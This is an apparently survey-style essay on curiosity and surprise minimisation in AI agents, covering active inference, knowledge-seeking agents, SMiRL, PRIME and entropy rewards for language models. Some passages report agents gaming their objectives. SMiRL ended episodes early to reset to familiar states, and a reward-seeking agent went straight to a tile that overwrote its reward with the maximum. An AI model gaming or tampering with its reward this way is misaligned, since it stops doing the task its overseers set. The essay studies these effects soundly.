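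Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that goals are predictions with high precision, meaning the brain gives great weight to any error in them. Some of these predictions, such as those about the body's internal state, are innate, and others come from habit or from parents and peers. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describe this as a bias towards optimism, in which the agent predicts a full stomach, finds it is hungry, and eats to make the prediction true.

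Optimism explains why a hungry agent leaves an empty room, but not why a well-fed one would leave a dark room with a full larder. The theory could have the agent predict variety, but that would be one more preference, and the agent would favour a television showing static as much as a library. The alternative is to value information directly. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) do this in *Curious Inferences*, arguing that minimising long-term prediction error, which they equate with minimising expected free energy, naturally prescribes curious actions.

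### Expected free energy and its two forms

An agent can't calculate the free energy of an observation that it hasn't made yet. To plan, an active inference agent averages over the observations it expects. Let c(e) be the probability of e under its fixed preferences. In the notation used so far, the expected free energy of an action is

G = Σ w(ν) · ν(e) · [log₂ w(ν) − log₂ (w(ν|e) · c(e))], summed over every candidate ν and observation e.

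The product w(ν) · ν(e) is the probability that ν is true and produces e. The brackets contain the agent's belief in ν before and after the observation, and its preference for the observation. The agent chooses the action with the lowest G.

Splitting the second logarithm gives one of the two standard forms. The terms with c(e) average to the surprisal of the observations under the preferences. The terms with w(ν) and w(ν|e) are the divergence between old and new beliefs with a minus sign:

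G = −Σ ξ(e) · log₂ c(e) − expected information gain.

The other form comes from Bayes' rule, by which w(ν) / w(ν|e) equals ξ(e) / ν(e). Substituting this into the definition gives

G = Σ w(ν) · ν(e) · [log₂ ξ(e) − log₂ ν(e) − log₂ c(e)].

The terms with ξ(e) and c(e) form a KL divergence, and the remaining term is the expected noise:

G = KL(ξ‖c) + Σ w(ν) · Ent(ν).

Researchers call the divergence "risk" and the noise "ambiguity". Risk is high if the agent expects observations in different proportions from those it prefers. Both forms assume exact Bayesian beliefs, and approximate beliefs add a term for the approximation error.

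Now suppose the agent has no preferences, so that c gives each of N possible observations the probability 1/N. The preference term is then log₂ N whatever the agent does, and

G = log₂ N − expected information gain.

If an agent has flat preferences over N possible observations, the action with the lowest expected free energy is the one with the most expected information, so the agent is a KL-KSA. N must be finite, because no flat distribution exists over an infinite set. The risk term is still present, and equals log₂ N minus the entropy of ξ. An agent that ignored risk and minimised only ambiguity would avoid noise without seeking knowledge. It would rate the constant bit and the blank signal equally, because neither is noisy.

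If the agent has preferences, its choice depends on how strong they are. Suppose every source in the earlier example shows either 0 or 1, and the blank signal always shows 0. If the agent prefers 0 to 1 by nine to one, the blank signal has an expected free energy of 0.15 bits and the unknown constant bit has 0.74, so the agent watches the blank signal. When it plans only one step ahead, it chooses the constant bit only if it prefers 0 by less than four to one. An active inference agent can therefore stay in a dark room if it likes the dark enough. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar point about animals, noting that a human doesn't expect to spend long in a dark room, although a bat might.

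### Where the information term comes from

The definition of G resembles that of variational free energy, but it differs in one place. Variational free energy compares the agent's beliefs after an observation with its model. Carrying that formula over to future observations would put w(ν|e) where G has w(ν):

Σ w(ν) · ν(e) · [log₂ w(ν|e) − log₂ (w(ν|e) · c(e))] = −Σ ξ(e) · log₂ c(e).

With w(ν|e), the beliefs cancel, leaving only the expected surprisal under the preferences. Using w(ν) instead subtracts the information gain. Variational free energy is never lower than surprisal, so an agent that reduces it lowers an upper bound on its surprise. But expected free energy, with exact beliefs, is never higher than the expected surprisal under the preferences, and an agent can reduce it by finding more to learn while its expected surprise stays the same.

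Three of the four authors who had offered expected free energy as the way out of the dark room examined the source of its information term a year later. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, distinguish two ways to pursue a preferred distribution. (The paper prints several formulas with signs reversed, which the versions here correct.)

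- An evidence objective makes the expected observations as probable as possible under the preferences, by maximising Σ ξ(e) · log₂ c(e).
- A divergence objective matches the whole distribution of expected observations to the preferences, by minimising KL(ξ‖c).

To illustrate the difference, Millidge and colleagues optimised a predicted distribution against a preference curve with two peaks. The prediction collapsed into a narrow spike at the higher peak under the evidence objective, but reproduced both peaks almost exactly under the divergence objective.

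An evidence objective is equivalent to reward maximisation. If c(e) is proportional to 2 to the power r(e), where r(e) is the reward for observation e, then log₂ c(e) is the reward plus a constant. An agent that minimises surprise relative to fixed preferences therefore explores only when it expects exploration to lead to more reward, as AIXI does.

The two objectives differ by the entropy of the predicted observations:

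−Σ ξ(e) · log₂ c(e) = KL(ξ‖c) + Ent(ξ).

Millidge and colleagues infer that an evidence objective pushes this entropy down, and information gain with it, whereas a divergence objective pushes both up. They conclude that information seeking comes from choosing a divergence objective rather than from maximising evidence or utility.

Their conclusion is right about where the information term enters, but the claim about evidence objectives needs a qualification. The evidence objective depends only on ξ and c, so it ranks two actions equally if they lead to the same predicted observations, however much the agent would learn from each. It does not penalise information as such, but the log ξ agent does, because it measures surprisal under its own predictions.

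Like the evidence objective, the divergence objective can't distinguish information from noise, because it depends only on ξ and c. With flat preferences, minimising KL(ξ‖c) means maximising the entropy of ξ, which is what Shannon-KSA does. Millidge and colleagues note that maximising this entropy raises the noise as well as the information gain. Expected free energy removes the attraction to noise by adding the ambiguity term to the divergence.

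The four sources show the difference at the first look, with flat preferences over 0 and 1:

| Quantity the agent minimises, in bits | Fair coin | Constant bit | Blank signal | Biased coin | What it watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal under its own predictions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Blank signal |
| Surprisal under flat preferences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Any source |
| Divergence from flat preferences | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Anything but the blank signal |
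| Expected free energy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.469 | Constant bit |

Only expected free energy favours the source the agent would learn most from. This advantage shrinks as the agent learns, because there is less information left to gain. Millidge and colleagues expect that in a deterministic world, minimising expected free energy eventually becomes the same as pursuing the evidence objective.

Millidge and colleagues also suggest that divergence objectives explain probability matching, which people show in choice experiments. If one option is rewarded 90% of the time and the other 10%, people often choose the better one about 90% of the time, although always choosing it would earn more. This is a proposed interpretation of earlier findings, and they call for experiments to test whether people pursue divergence objectives.

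### The case for expected free energy

Noor Sajid and co-authors defend expected free energy on other grounds, pointing out that it contains two established theories as special cases. It reduces to optimal Bayesian design, the theory of choosing the most informative experiment, when there are no preferences, and to expected utility when there is no uncertainty about hidden causes. Lancelot Da Costa and co-authors defend it by arguing that risk and ambiguity describe any organism that satisfies certain physical assumptions about how living things persist in their surroundings.

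The argument from special cases gives a good reason to use expected free energy, since one formula covers both goals in the same units, but it doesn't show that the formula follows from avoiding surprise. The physical argument would show more, but it concerns organisms that keep to a characteristic range of states. That means matching a distribution, which Millidge and colleagues call a divergence objective. The two sides can therefore agree on the mathematics and still disagree about whether "minimising surprise" is a fair name for it.

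Defenders can also hold that the principle doesn't need to be proved. Seth and colleagues end their reply to Sun and Firestone by saying that its lasting value is in the testable hypotheses it generates, including those from models of expected free energy. Klein, who commented on the same exchange, wants more than testable hypotheses. He compares theories of the brain to theories of grammar, which can account for the right sentences without describing how speakers produce them. Likewise, a formula that yields curious behaviour may fail to describe what motivates a brain.

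### Knowledge seekers and active inference in one notation

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, by Martin Biehl and colleagues, provides a way to test whether active inference requires expected free energy. It separates four elements that the theory combines: inference, a variational approximation that makes the inference practical, an objective, and a rule for choosing actions.

A universal agent's belief updates are a special case of those in active inference. Active inference models usually contain hidden states that change over time and produce observations. If the state is instead the whole history of actions and observations, only the laws of the environment remain hidden. The agent's predictions and updates are then those of the mixture ξ.

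Early active inference agents didn't need to learn those laws. In the 2015 model that Biehl and colleagues reconstruct, Friston and his co-authors gave the agent the true dynamics, so it could be uncertain only about the present state. Its ambiguity term steered it towards observations that revealed that state. A 2017 version added a term for information about the model's unknown parameters, which Biehl and colleagues identify with the information gain of knowledge-seeking agents. The later agent's objective therefore includes KL-KSA's utility.

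Biehl and colleagues also find that the same machinery works with KL-KSA's objective or empowerment in place of expected free energy. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Some active inference papers say that expected free energy follows from variational free energy. Biehl and colleagues looked for a model in which ordinary variational inference would lead directly to the 2015 version of active inference, but they couldn't find one in the literature or construct one. Such a model may still exist, but their failure to find one is consistent with the algebra above, in which the information term appears only after a change to the formula.

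A universal agent plans with policies, which let it respond to what it learns, while the active inference models in this comparison evaluate fixed sequences of actions. In the earlier example of the gambler with two plays left, the best policy averages 1.04 wins because it can switch coins after a loss, and the best fixed sequence averages 1. A planner limited to fixed sequences undervalues information even as a means to reward, so in practice it needs an explicit information term, whereas AIXI does not.

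### Self-AIXI and free energy

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that AIXI's planning already amounts to minimising expected free energy, and that universal agents are therefore inherently curious. They build on Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and others proposed in 2023.

Self-AIXI avoids AIXI's search through every possible future by predicting its own behaviour. It keeps a mixture ξ over environments and a mixture ζ (zeta) over policies. It updates ζ according to how well each policy predicts the agent's actions. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will afterwards behave as ζ predicts. Under suitable conditions, its performance converges to AIXI's.

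Hayashi and Takahashi connect this agent to free energy in three steps:

1. They turn the values of actions into probabilities with a softmax, a formula that gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to its value. Actions worth 3 and 1 get probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Choosing the most valuable action is then the same as choosing the most probable one.
2. They define free energy as the divergence between the optimal agent's distribution over actions and futures and the learning agent's distribution. They split it into a prediction error and a second part, which they call regularisation.
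3. They show that the regularisation equals the gap between the optimal policy and ζ, minus the mutual information between the agent's actions and its future. They read this mutual information as empowerment.

The argument assumes that the true environment is in the agent's class of environments, that computation is unlimited, and that the agent can approximate its own empowerment. It also adds a penalty to Self-AIXI for the gap between ζ and the optimal policy. The original agent doesn't have this penalty, which depends on the optimal policy even though the agent doesn't know that policy.

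Even then, the information in the formula is empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions determine what happens, whereas KL-KSA seeks information about which environment is true. An agent with a lever that is certain to replace coin flips with silence has up to 1 bit of empowerment, because the result reveals whether it pulled the lever, but it learns nothing about its environment by pulling. An agent that can only watch an unknown constant bit has no empowerment, but it gains 1 bit of information from its first look.

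Convergence to the optimal policy does not make an agent seek empowerment either. Variational empowerment, the quantity in the paper's title, underestimates true empowerment by the gap between the two policies. As Self-AIXI learns, the gap closes and the estimate rises to the true value, but the agent gains no more control. AIXI also has no built-in drive to reduce its uncertainty. Such a drive would make it go back to the neglected action that had come to bring the maximum reward, and the good enough effect shows that it may never do so.

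The identification has little bearing on a pure surprise minimiser, because the softmax can be applied to any values. The same three steps apply to the log ξ agent, whose reward for each observation is log₂ ξ(e), so its planning also counts as minimising free energy. Given the four sources, it would still watch the blank signal and never look at the constant bit.

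## Experiments in grid worlds and video games

Nobody can run an agent that uses Solomonoff's prior, so every experiment tests a substitute. The closest substitutes keep the Bayesian mixture and the planning equation but use a class of environments small enough to run in a web browser. The agents that play video games don't use the mixture. They are neural networks that learn by trial and error from a reward that resembles one of the utilities defined earlier.

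### Knowledge seekers in a small maze

Aslanides and colleagues ran three knowledge-seeking agents in a maze of ten by ten tiles. At each step, an agent moves to a neighbouring tile or stands still, then observes which of the four adjacent tiles are walls and whether it has received a reward. One tile holds a dispenser, which gives a reward three-quarters of the time when the agent stands on it. The agents don't value the reward itself, but it is the only observation that distinguishes the dispenser from an empty tile.

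Each agent started with one of two classes of candidate environments. In the first, the agent knows the layout of the maze and how often the dispenser gives a reward, but not where the dispenser is. This class has 100 candidates, one for each tile, so the agent can learn at most 6.6 bits. In the second, the agent must also find out where the walls are, how many dispensers there are and how often each one gives a reward. It holds separate beliefs about every tile, so it learns nothing about the others from finding one dispenser.

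In a test that Aslanides named "Hooked on noise", a tile beside the starting position produces a random observation at every step. There are so many possible observations that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to meet by exploring. The entropy-seeking agents, Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA, stopped exploring and watched this tile, while KL-KSA explored the maze normally. Aslanides built the tile to trap the entropy seekers, so the experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests it. KL-KSA's task was also easy, because watching the tile could not change its beliefs.

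Aslanides also measured how much of the ordinary maze each agent had visited after 200 steps. The figures are percentages of the reachable tiles, averaged over 50 runs, with one standard deviation:

| Agent | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Layout and dispensers unknown |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

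KL-KSA's lead in the first column is weak evidence, because part of its extra coverage comes from walking at random after it has finished learning. Once an agent with 100 candidates finds the dispenser, it has nothing left to learn. Every action then has a value of zero for KL-KSA, which breaks ties at random and wanders through the maze. The entropy seekers stay on the dispenser, because its payouts are the only noise in the maze and give them 0.81 bits per step in Shannon's measure. A KL-KSA agent that found the dispenser on its tenth step would have learned everything it could, but might still get a low coverage score.

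The second column is a better test, because the agent can always learn more from any tile. After n visits to a tile without a payout, the agent assigns probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the tile being empty, which reaches 0.9 after eight visits. KL-KSA visited over 90% of the maze in its first 100 steps on average.

The gap between Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA in this column probably has little to do with their objectives. The software can't search every possible future, so it samples some, using a method that requires upper and lower limits on utility. Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper limit, so the programmer must guess one. If the guess is too low, the planner overrates very improbable observations. For example, after 98 fruitless visits to a tile, the agent still assigns a payout a probability of 0.01 and would value it at 6.6 bits. If the guess is too high, the planner barely distinguishes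 between plans and chooses badly. Aslanides attributes Shannon-KSA's low score to this problem.

With 100 candidates, both entropy seekers collected more reward than the reward-seeking Bayesian agent. This contradicts the theory, under which no agent with the same beliefs should beat an optimal reward seeker on average. The entropy seekers did have an incentive to stay on the dispenser, since it was also the only source of noise. Aslanides increased the reward seeker's planning samples from 600 to 2,000 per step and got a similar result. He considered a programming error implausible and left the result unexplained.

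The result shows how far these agents are from ideal ones. Their planner looks six steps ahead. With five actions, there are 15,625 possible six-action sequences, even before counting observations, and the planner samples only 600 futures. It wastes many of these on plans such as moving left and right repeatedly, because it cannot detect when a plan returns to the same place. The agents' beliefs are much closer to the theory, since their updates are exact or nearly so and the true maze fits their assumptions by construction.

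Aslanides and his colleagues did not test a surprise minimiser. The theory predicts that the log ξ agent with 100 candidates would never leave its corner. On any tile it hasn't tried, it assigns a probability of 0.0075 to a payout and so expects about 0.06 bits of surprisal. If it stays on the same tile without a payout, its expected surprisal falls at every time step, but moving to a new tile would raise it again.

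### A surprise minimiser for video games

SMiRL, the surprise-minimising algorithm mentioned earlier, tests whether avoiding surprise can produce useful behaviour without any reward from a game or a task. Berseth and colleagues give the agent a probability model p of the states it has seen so far in the current episode. Each step then has three parts:

1. The agent acts and observes the new state s.
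2. It receives the reward log p(s), which is higher the more familiar the state is.
3. It adds s to its record and fits p again.

A new episode begins with an empty record.

In Tetris, where the player arranges falling blocks into full rows, p treats every cell of the board separately. The probability that a cell is full is the share of past frames in which it was full. If a cell was full in one frame out of ten, it adds 0.15 bits of surprisal when it is empty and 3.3 bits when it is full. The game keeps adding blocks, so an agent has to clear rows to keep the board looking the same.

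The agent sees the parameters of p and the number of steps so far, as well as the state, so the next reward depends only on what the agent can see and do, and standard learning methods apply. Otherwise, the same board could earn a high reward in one episode and a low one in another for no reason the agent could detect. The agent can also learn to influence p. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot outdoors in changing weather. If it builds a shelter, the inside is unfamiliar at first, but it stays the same and soon becomes the most probable thing the robot sees.

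SMiRL learned to play Tetris almost perfectly on a board four cells wide and ten high. It stopped losing games and matched an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. In two scenes from the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. It also trained a simulated humanoid robot to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects struck it. Two curiosity methods did badly in the same tasks. In Tetris they built ever more varied patterns of blocks, and the humanoids they trained jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

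Surprise minimisation worked less well when the agent had to explore first. On a moving treadmill, the humanoid learned a good walking gait only after Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for novelty. The agent in the maze with the safe room needed a similar bonus for visiting new locations. An ideal agent would plan ahead and conclude that the search was worth some early surprise. SMiRL doesn't plan, so it can only learn the value of a safe room after reaching one.

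Berseth and colleagues restrict their claims to unstable environments, where disruptive things happen whatever the agent does. They measure instability by comparing the entropy of the states visited under SMiRL, a curiosity method and random actions. In Tetris, random play gives an estimated entropy of 17.1, the curiosity method raises it only to 18.6, and SMiRL lowers it to 5.2. In the Atari game Berzerk, random play gives 180.0, the curiosity method 197.2 and SMiRL 177.1. Random play in Berzerk is already nearly as orderly as SMiRL can make it, so minimising surprise teaches the agent little. The researchers expect SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games for this reason.

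In Doom, SMiRL learned to end each training episode as soon as possible, because a new episode put it back in a familiar starting state. Berseth and colleagues had to make the agent invulnerable during training. In Tetris, it could lose quickly by stacking every piece in one tower, so they let the episode continue after a lost game and kept the record of past states. The theory gives reason to expect this problem, since the log ξ agent has a similar weakness and prefers death to ten coin flips if death counts as zero utility.

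SMiRL differs from the log ξ agent mainly in seeking familiar states instead of predictable ones. Its model ignores the order of states and the agent's actions. If a lamp is on at every even step and off at every odd one, the log ξ agent soon learns the pattern and is never surprised again. SMiRL's model only records that the lamp is on half the time, so every step has a surprisal of 1 bit, as it would if a fair coin flip set the lamp. SMiRL therefore avoids regular change as much as it avoids noise. Its success in Tetris shows that keeping a state familiar can require skill, but doesn't show how an agent behaves when it can predict a changing world.

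The starting record can also give a SMiRL agent preferences. When Berseth and colleagues began a Tetris episode with a picture of a box or a checkerboard in the record, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble the picture. Surprise measured against such a record is close to surprise in active inference, except that SMiRL's record keeps changing as the agent acts.

### The noisy TV problem and its remedies

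Many curiosity methods reward an agent for its own prediction errors. Suppose one pixel of a television showing static is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction is ½, and its squared error stays at ¼ however long the agent watches. For a pixel that never changes, the error soon falls to zero. An agent that maximises prediction error therefore has a lasting reason to watch the static. This is the noisy TV problem, for which *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2010 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Prediction error and Shannon-KSA's utility share the fault of including the noise.

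The two curiosity methods in the SMiRL experiments try to limit the problem by changing what the agent predicts. ICM, which Deepak Pathak and others published in 2017, predicts only those features of the next observation that help identify the agent's last action. Static that changes by itself doesn't help identify the action, so ICM can ignore it. This approach helps less if the agent causes the noise, for example by pressing a button that tosses a coin.

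Random network distillation (RND), which Yuri Burda and others published in 2018, gives the agent a neural network with random weights that never change. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output for each observation. The error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they recur. The correct output for a given picture is always the same, so if a television shows ten pictures in random order, the error becomes small once the agent has seen all ten often enough. But if every frame of static is new, the error may stay large. RND measures novelty, which approximates information gain only where unfamiliar states are also the ones the agent can learn from.

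Ensemble disagreement comes closer to KL-KSA. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) explains why it resists noise. The agent trains several models to predict what happens next, and its reward is the variance between their predictions. For the pixel of static, all the models learn to predict ½. Each still has an error of ¼, but their predictions agree, so the reward disappears. In an unexplored corridor, their predictions differ and the reward is high. KL-KSA's expected information gain behaves the same way.

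A few networks are a poor substitute for a weighted class of candidates. Networks with the same design and training data can agree because they share a mistake, and the agent then stops exploring something it hasn't learned. The opposite error can occur early in training, when each network may fit accidental patterns in the little static it has seen, so the networks disagree about a television whose static contains nothing to learn. A 2025 method called PTS-BE gives the comparison a firmer basis. As Furutanpey and Dustdar describe it, the method uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure disagreement among an ensemble of Bayesian models. If each model counts by its current weight, this divergence equals the expected information gain, although the result is only as good as the set of models.

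Another remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Furutanpey and Dustdar cite AMA, a 2022 method in which the agent learns the variance it can't remove and subtracts it from its prediction error. The method depends on the accuracy of that estimate. If the agent estimates the noise of the static pixel at 0.20 when it is 0.25, it keeps getting a reward of 0.05 per frame. The reward from anything it can learn about eventually falls below that, so it ends up watching the television. If it overestimates the noise, it gives up too early. An agent that mistook the output of a pseudo-random generator for noise would subtract the whole error and never try to work out the rule.

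### Choosing a direction for each episode

An agent that minimises surprise learns little in a quiet environment. Maximising surprise has the same problem in an environment that stays noisy whatever the agent does. Earlier methods tried to combine the benefits of the two objectives by training two players against each other or by alternating between the objectives on a fixed schedule. Hugessen and colleagues instead let the agent learn which objective suits its environment.

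They use SMiRL's probability model for both objectives. The minimiser's reward is log p(s) and the maximiser's is −log p(s). Before each episode, a simple learning rule picks one of the two. It favours the objective that has had the better results so far, plus a bonus for the one it has tried less often. After the episode, the chosen objective gets the score

|H − H_random| / H_random,

where H is the entropy of the states that the agent visited and H_random is the figure for random actions. If random actions give an entropy of 20, minimising brings it down to 8 and maximising raises it to 26, the scores are 0.6 and 0.3, so the agent settles on minimising. The idea is that a large difference from random behaviour, in either direction, shows that the agent has some control over its surroundings.

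Hugessen and colleagues built two small worlds to test this. In Maze, only the agent moves, and there is one exit. The minimiser stood still, while the maximiser found the exit. In Butterflies, the agent can catch insects that move at random. The minimiser caught them, which stopped them moving, and the maximiser avoided them. The adaptive agent maximised surprise in Maze. In the larger Butterflies world, a 32-by-32 grid, it minimised surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. It also chose to minimise surprise in Tetris and learned to survive the full 200 steps.

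The rule picks whichever goal, maximising or minimising entropy, lets the agent change its surroundings most, and this may not be the goal a human player would choose. In the smaller Butterflies world, a ten by ten grid, even random movement catches most of the butterflies, so catching the rest changes the entropy no more than avoiding them does. The adaptive agent settled on maximising and avoided the butterflies. When Hugessen and colleagues varied the density of butterflies in the large grid, the agent maximised entropy at high density, minimised it at very low density and wavered in between.

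The results in ready-made games were mixed. In simplified versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout, the adaptive agent behaved much like an agent trained on the score. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, agents that played for the score had about the same entropy as random ones, so controlling entropy gave no useful guidance. In the original Freeway, played from images, the adaptive agent did slightly better than the maximiser but worse than an agent trained on the score, and the minimiser scored nothing.

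These experiments compare agents with exactly opposite objectives, as a comparison of the log ξ agent with Shannon-KSA would. The surprise maximiser isn't a knowledge seeker, because it seeks improbable states whether or not it learns from them. A knowledge seeker would treat butterflies differently. A KL-KSA that already knew how butterflies moved could learn nothing from watching them, so it would have no reason to catch or avoid them unless they interfered with its own experiments.

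### Rewarding information and penalising noise

PRIME, which Furutanpey and Dustdar introduced in July 2026, uses a single objective in place of a choice between two. The value of an action is

expected information gain − λ · expected noise,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at zero this is KL-KSA's utility for one step. The penalty makes the agent seek knowledge while there is some to be had and quiet afterwards. Furutanpey and Dustdar start from the information term of expected free energy and add the noise penalty themselves, since the standard formula has no such term when the agent can see the full state of its world.

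The four sources from the worked example show how this objective differs from those of KL-KSA and the log ξ agent. If λ is ½, a first look at the constant bit is worth 1 bit, compared with 0.30 for the biased coin, 0 for the blank signal and −0.5 for the fair coin. Given enough steps, an agent that planned perfectly would look at the constant bit once, toss the biased coin until one side led by two, and watch the blank signal from then on. KL-KSA would keep tossing the biased coin forever, whereas the log ξ agent would never toss it. Like the log ξ agent, this agent also avoids the lever that may start the coin flips, because over ten steps the lever offers 1 bit of information and 5 bits of noise, for a net value of −1.5.

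PRIME only approximates this objective. Furutanpey and Dustdar planned to measure information gain by how much five networks disagreed in their estimates of future returns. But the networks learned from the same targets and became almost identical. In Butterflies, the variance between them fell from about 0.0006 early in training to 0.0000005 at the end, so it added almost nothing to the reward. PRIME instead uses a bonus that shrinks with the number of times the agent has taken the same action in the same situation. With the published settings, the bonus is about 0.23 for an action the agent has never tried and 0.004 after 99 tries.

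In this count, a situation consists of the agent's position and the number of butterflies still alive, but not where the butterflies are. Furutanpey and Dustdar argue from the theory that there is nothing to learn from the butterflies' positions, because they move at random by a fixed rule. But the designers thereby decided for the agent which part of the world was noise, whereas KL-KSA has to work that out from its observations.

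Their experiments use the two small worlds of Hugessen and colleagues, rebuilt on ten by ten grids with six butterflies. All methods kept the same settings in both worlds, and every figure is an average over 15 training runs. For Maze, the score is the best share of successes that the agent reached over any 20 consecutive episodes:

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Maze, best success rate |
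|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task's own reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

PRIME did reasonably well in both worlds, whereas SMiRL failed in Maze and ensemble disagreement caught fewer butterflies than random movement. But RND, which has no term for minimising surprise, also succeeded in both, doing slightly worse than PRIME in Butterflies and clearly better in Maze. The results therefore don't show that an agent needs the noise penalty to handle both kinds of world.

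The noise penalty also had little to do with the butterflies PRIME caught. Each catch leaves fewer butterflies alive, which creates new situations to count and so brings new bonuses. Furutanpey and Dustdar say this was the main incentive. Based on their figures for the last fifth of training, the penalty was at most about 0.002 per step, while the bonus was about 0.006. PRIME also withholds the penalty when the next few steps offer enough novelty, and it did so in 70% of the batches of training data from Butterflies.

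The task scores have another weakness as tests of the theory, because they reward behaviour the objective may not require. Each butterfly picks one of five moves at random, which adds about 2.3 bits of noise per step away from the walls, or about 14 bits for all six, so a good surprise minimiser should catch as many as it can. SMiRL caught barely more than an agent moving at random, perhaps because it trained for only 250,000 steps, compared with 10 million in the experiments of Hugessen and colleagues. A pure information seeker has no such reason to catch butterflies, so the low score of ensemble disagreement doesn't show that it failed to seek information.

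The same problem develops over time in Maze. Late in training, PRIME reached the exit in only 4% of episodes, and all the other agents without external reward stopped going there too. The theory predicts this for an agent that values information, because once the agent knows the maze, the exit is no more interesting than any other tile. The resulting behaviour can look like forgetting.

Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that their experiments don't test whether PRIME avoids noise. Once the agent catches the butterflies, they don't come back, so neither world contains a lasting source of noise. Furutanpey and Dustdar also leave a direct comparison with the adaptive agent to later work. Beyond small grids, PRIME would need another measure of novelty, because an agent that sees images hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice.

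### Predictions confirmed and predictions untested

The best-supported prediction about knowledge seekers is that noise attracts an agent that values improbable observations and leaves KL-KSA indifferent. It held for Bayesian agents whose utilities match the definitions, but the maze they were tested in was built to show the difference. The studies of SMiRL and the adaptive agent support the prediction that a surprise minimiser acts skilfully to suppress disturbances but stays put if nothing disturbs it. That evidence comes from learned agents and concerns familiar states. No study here tested a Bayesian agent with the log ξ utility or with Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking utility.

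These experiments don't test the sharpest differences between the agents. Only KL-KSA pulls the lever that may start the noise, but no experiment offered both KL-KSA and the log ξ agent such a choice. The maze with the safe room comes closest to the lever that may stop the noise, but the added exploration bonus makes it impossible to say how much the agent would have searched if it were only trying to avoid surprise. None of the experiments tested PRIME in a world that contains both a permanent source of noise and something worth learning.

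The predictions about self-deception have been only partly tested. Aslanides put a tile in the maze that lets an agent replace its own reward signal with the largest possible number. The reward-seeking agent searched for the dispenser until this tile came within the six steps it could plan ahead, then went straight to it and ignored everything else. He reports no such test for a knowledge seeker, which should ignore the tile once it knows what the tile does. He also reproduced the effect of a bad prior with a reward seeker that believed the neighbouring tiles were traps and stayed in its corner for the whole run. A KL-KSA with the same prior should eventually step onto one of those tiles if it has nothing else to learn, but he doesn't report testing this.

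These runs are too short to test the long-run theorems. An experiment of 200 steps in a maze with a few dozen open tiles can show that KL-KSA explores quickly, but not that it learns to predict the results of actions it never takes. None of these studies measured the accuracy of such predictions.

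## What the difference means for curiosity-driven AI

An agent in a maze or a video game learns about a world outside itself. Since 2025, researchers have also given language models intrinsic rewards for the text they write. Some reward a model for assigning high probability to its words, and others reward it for writing text to which it assigns low probability. Both approaches have raised scores on mathematics tests.

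### Rewards for confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train models to reason. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks each against the known correct answer, and training makes the correct answers more probable.

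Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, trained models without checking their responses against known answers. Their method, RENT, sets the reward for a response to minus the average entropy of the model's token probabilities. If the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.5 bits. If it gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.57 bits and the reward is higher.

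They trained six models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, separately on each of five benchmarks. For comparison, they also tried a reward for putting the answer in the required format and a reward that was 0 or 1 at random. These are the percentages of correct answers for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward | Random reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
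| GSM8K (school word problems) | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 76.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| AMC (school competition) | 42.3 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 51.8 |
| AIME (harder competition) | 11.0 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 27.0 |
| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 31.1 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 36.5 |

RENT clearly beat both comparisons on AIME, although even the random reward brought 4.6 of RENT's 16 points. But except on GSM8K, which has separate training problems, the models practised on the same problems they were later tested on, without seeing the answers. On GSM8K, RENT beat the format reward in only three of the six models, and the difference was large only for Mistral-7B (49% against 39%).

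Other studies report similar gains. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with negative entropy as the only reward. The model matched or beat strong methods that used 60,000 labelled examples. They also lowered the entropy of a 32-billion-parameter model's outputs as it answered, without any training. That model then matched or beat GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

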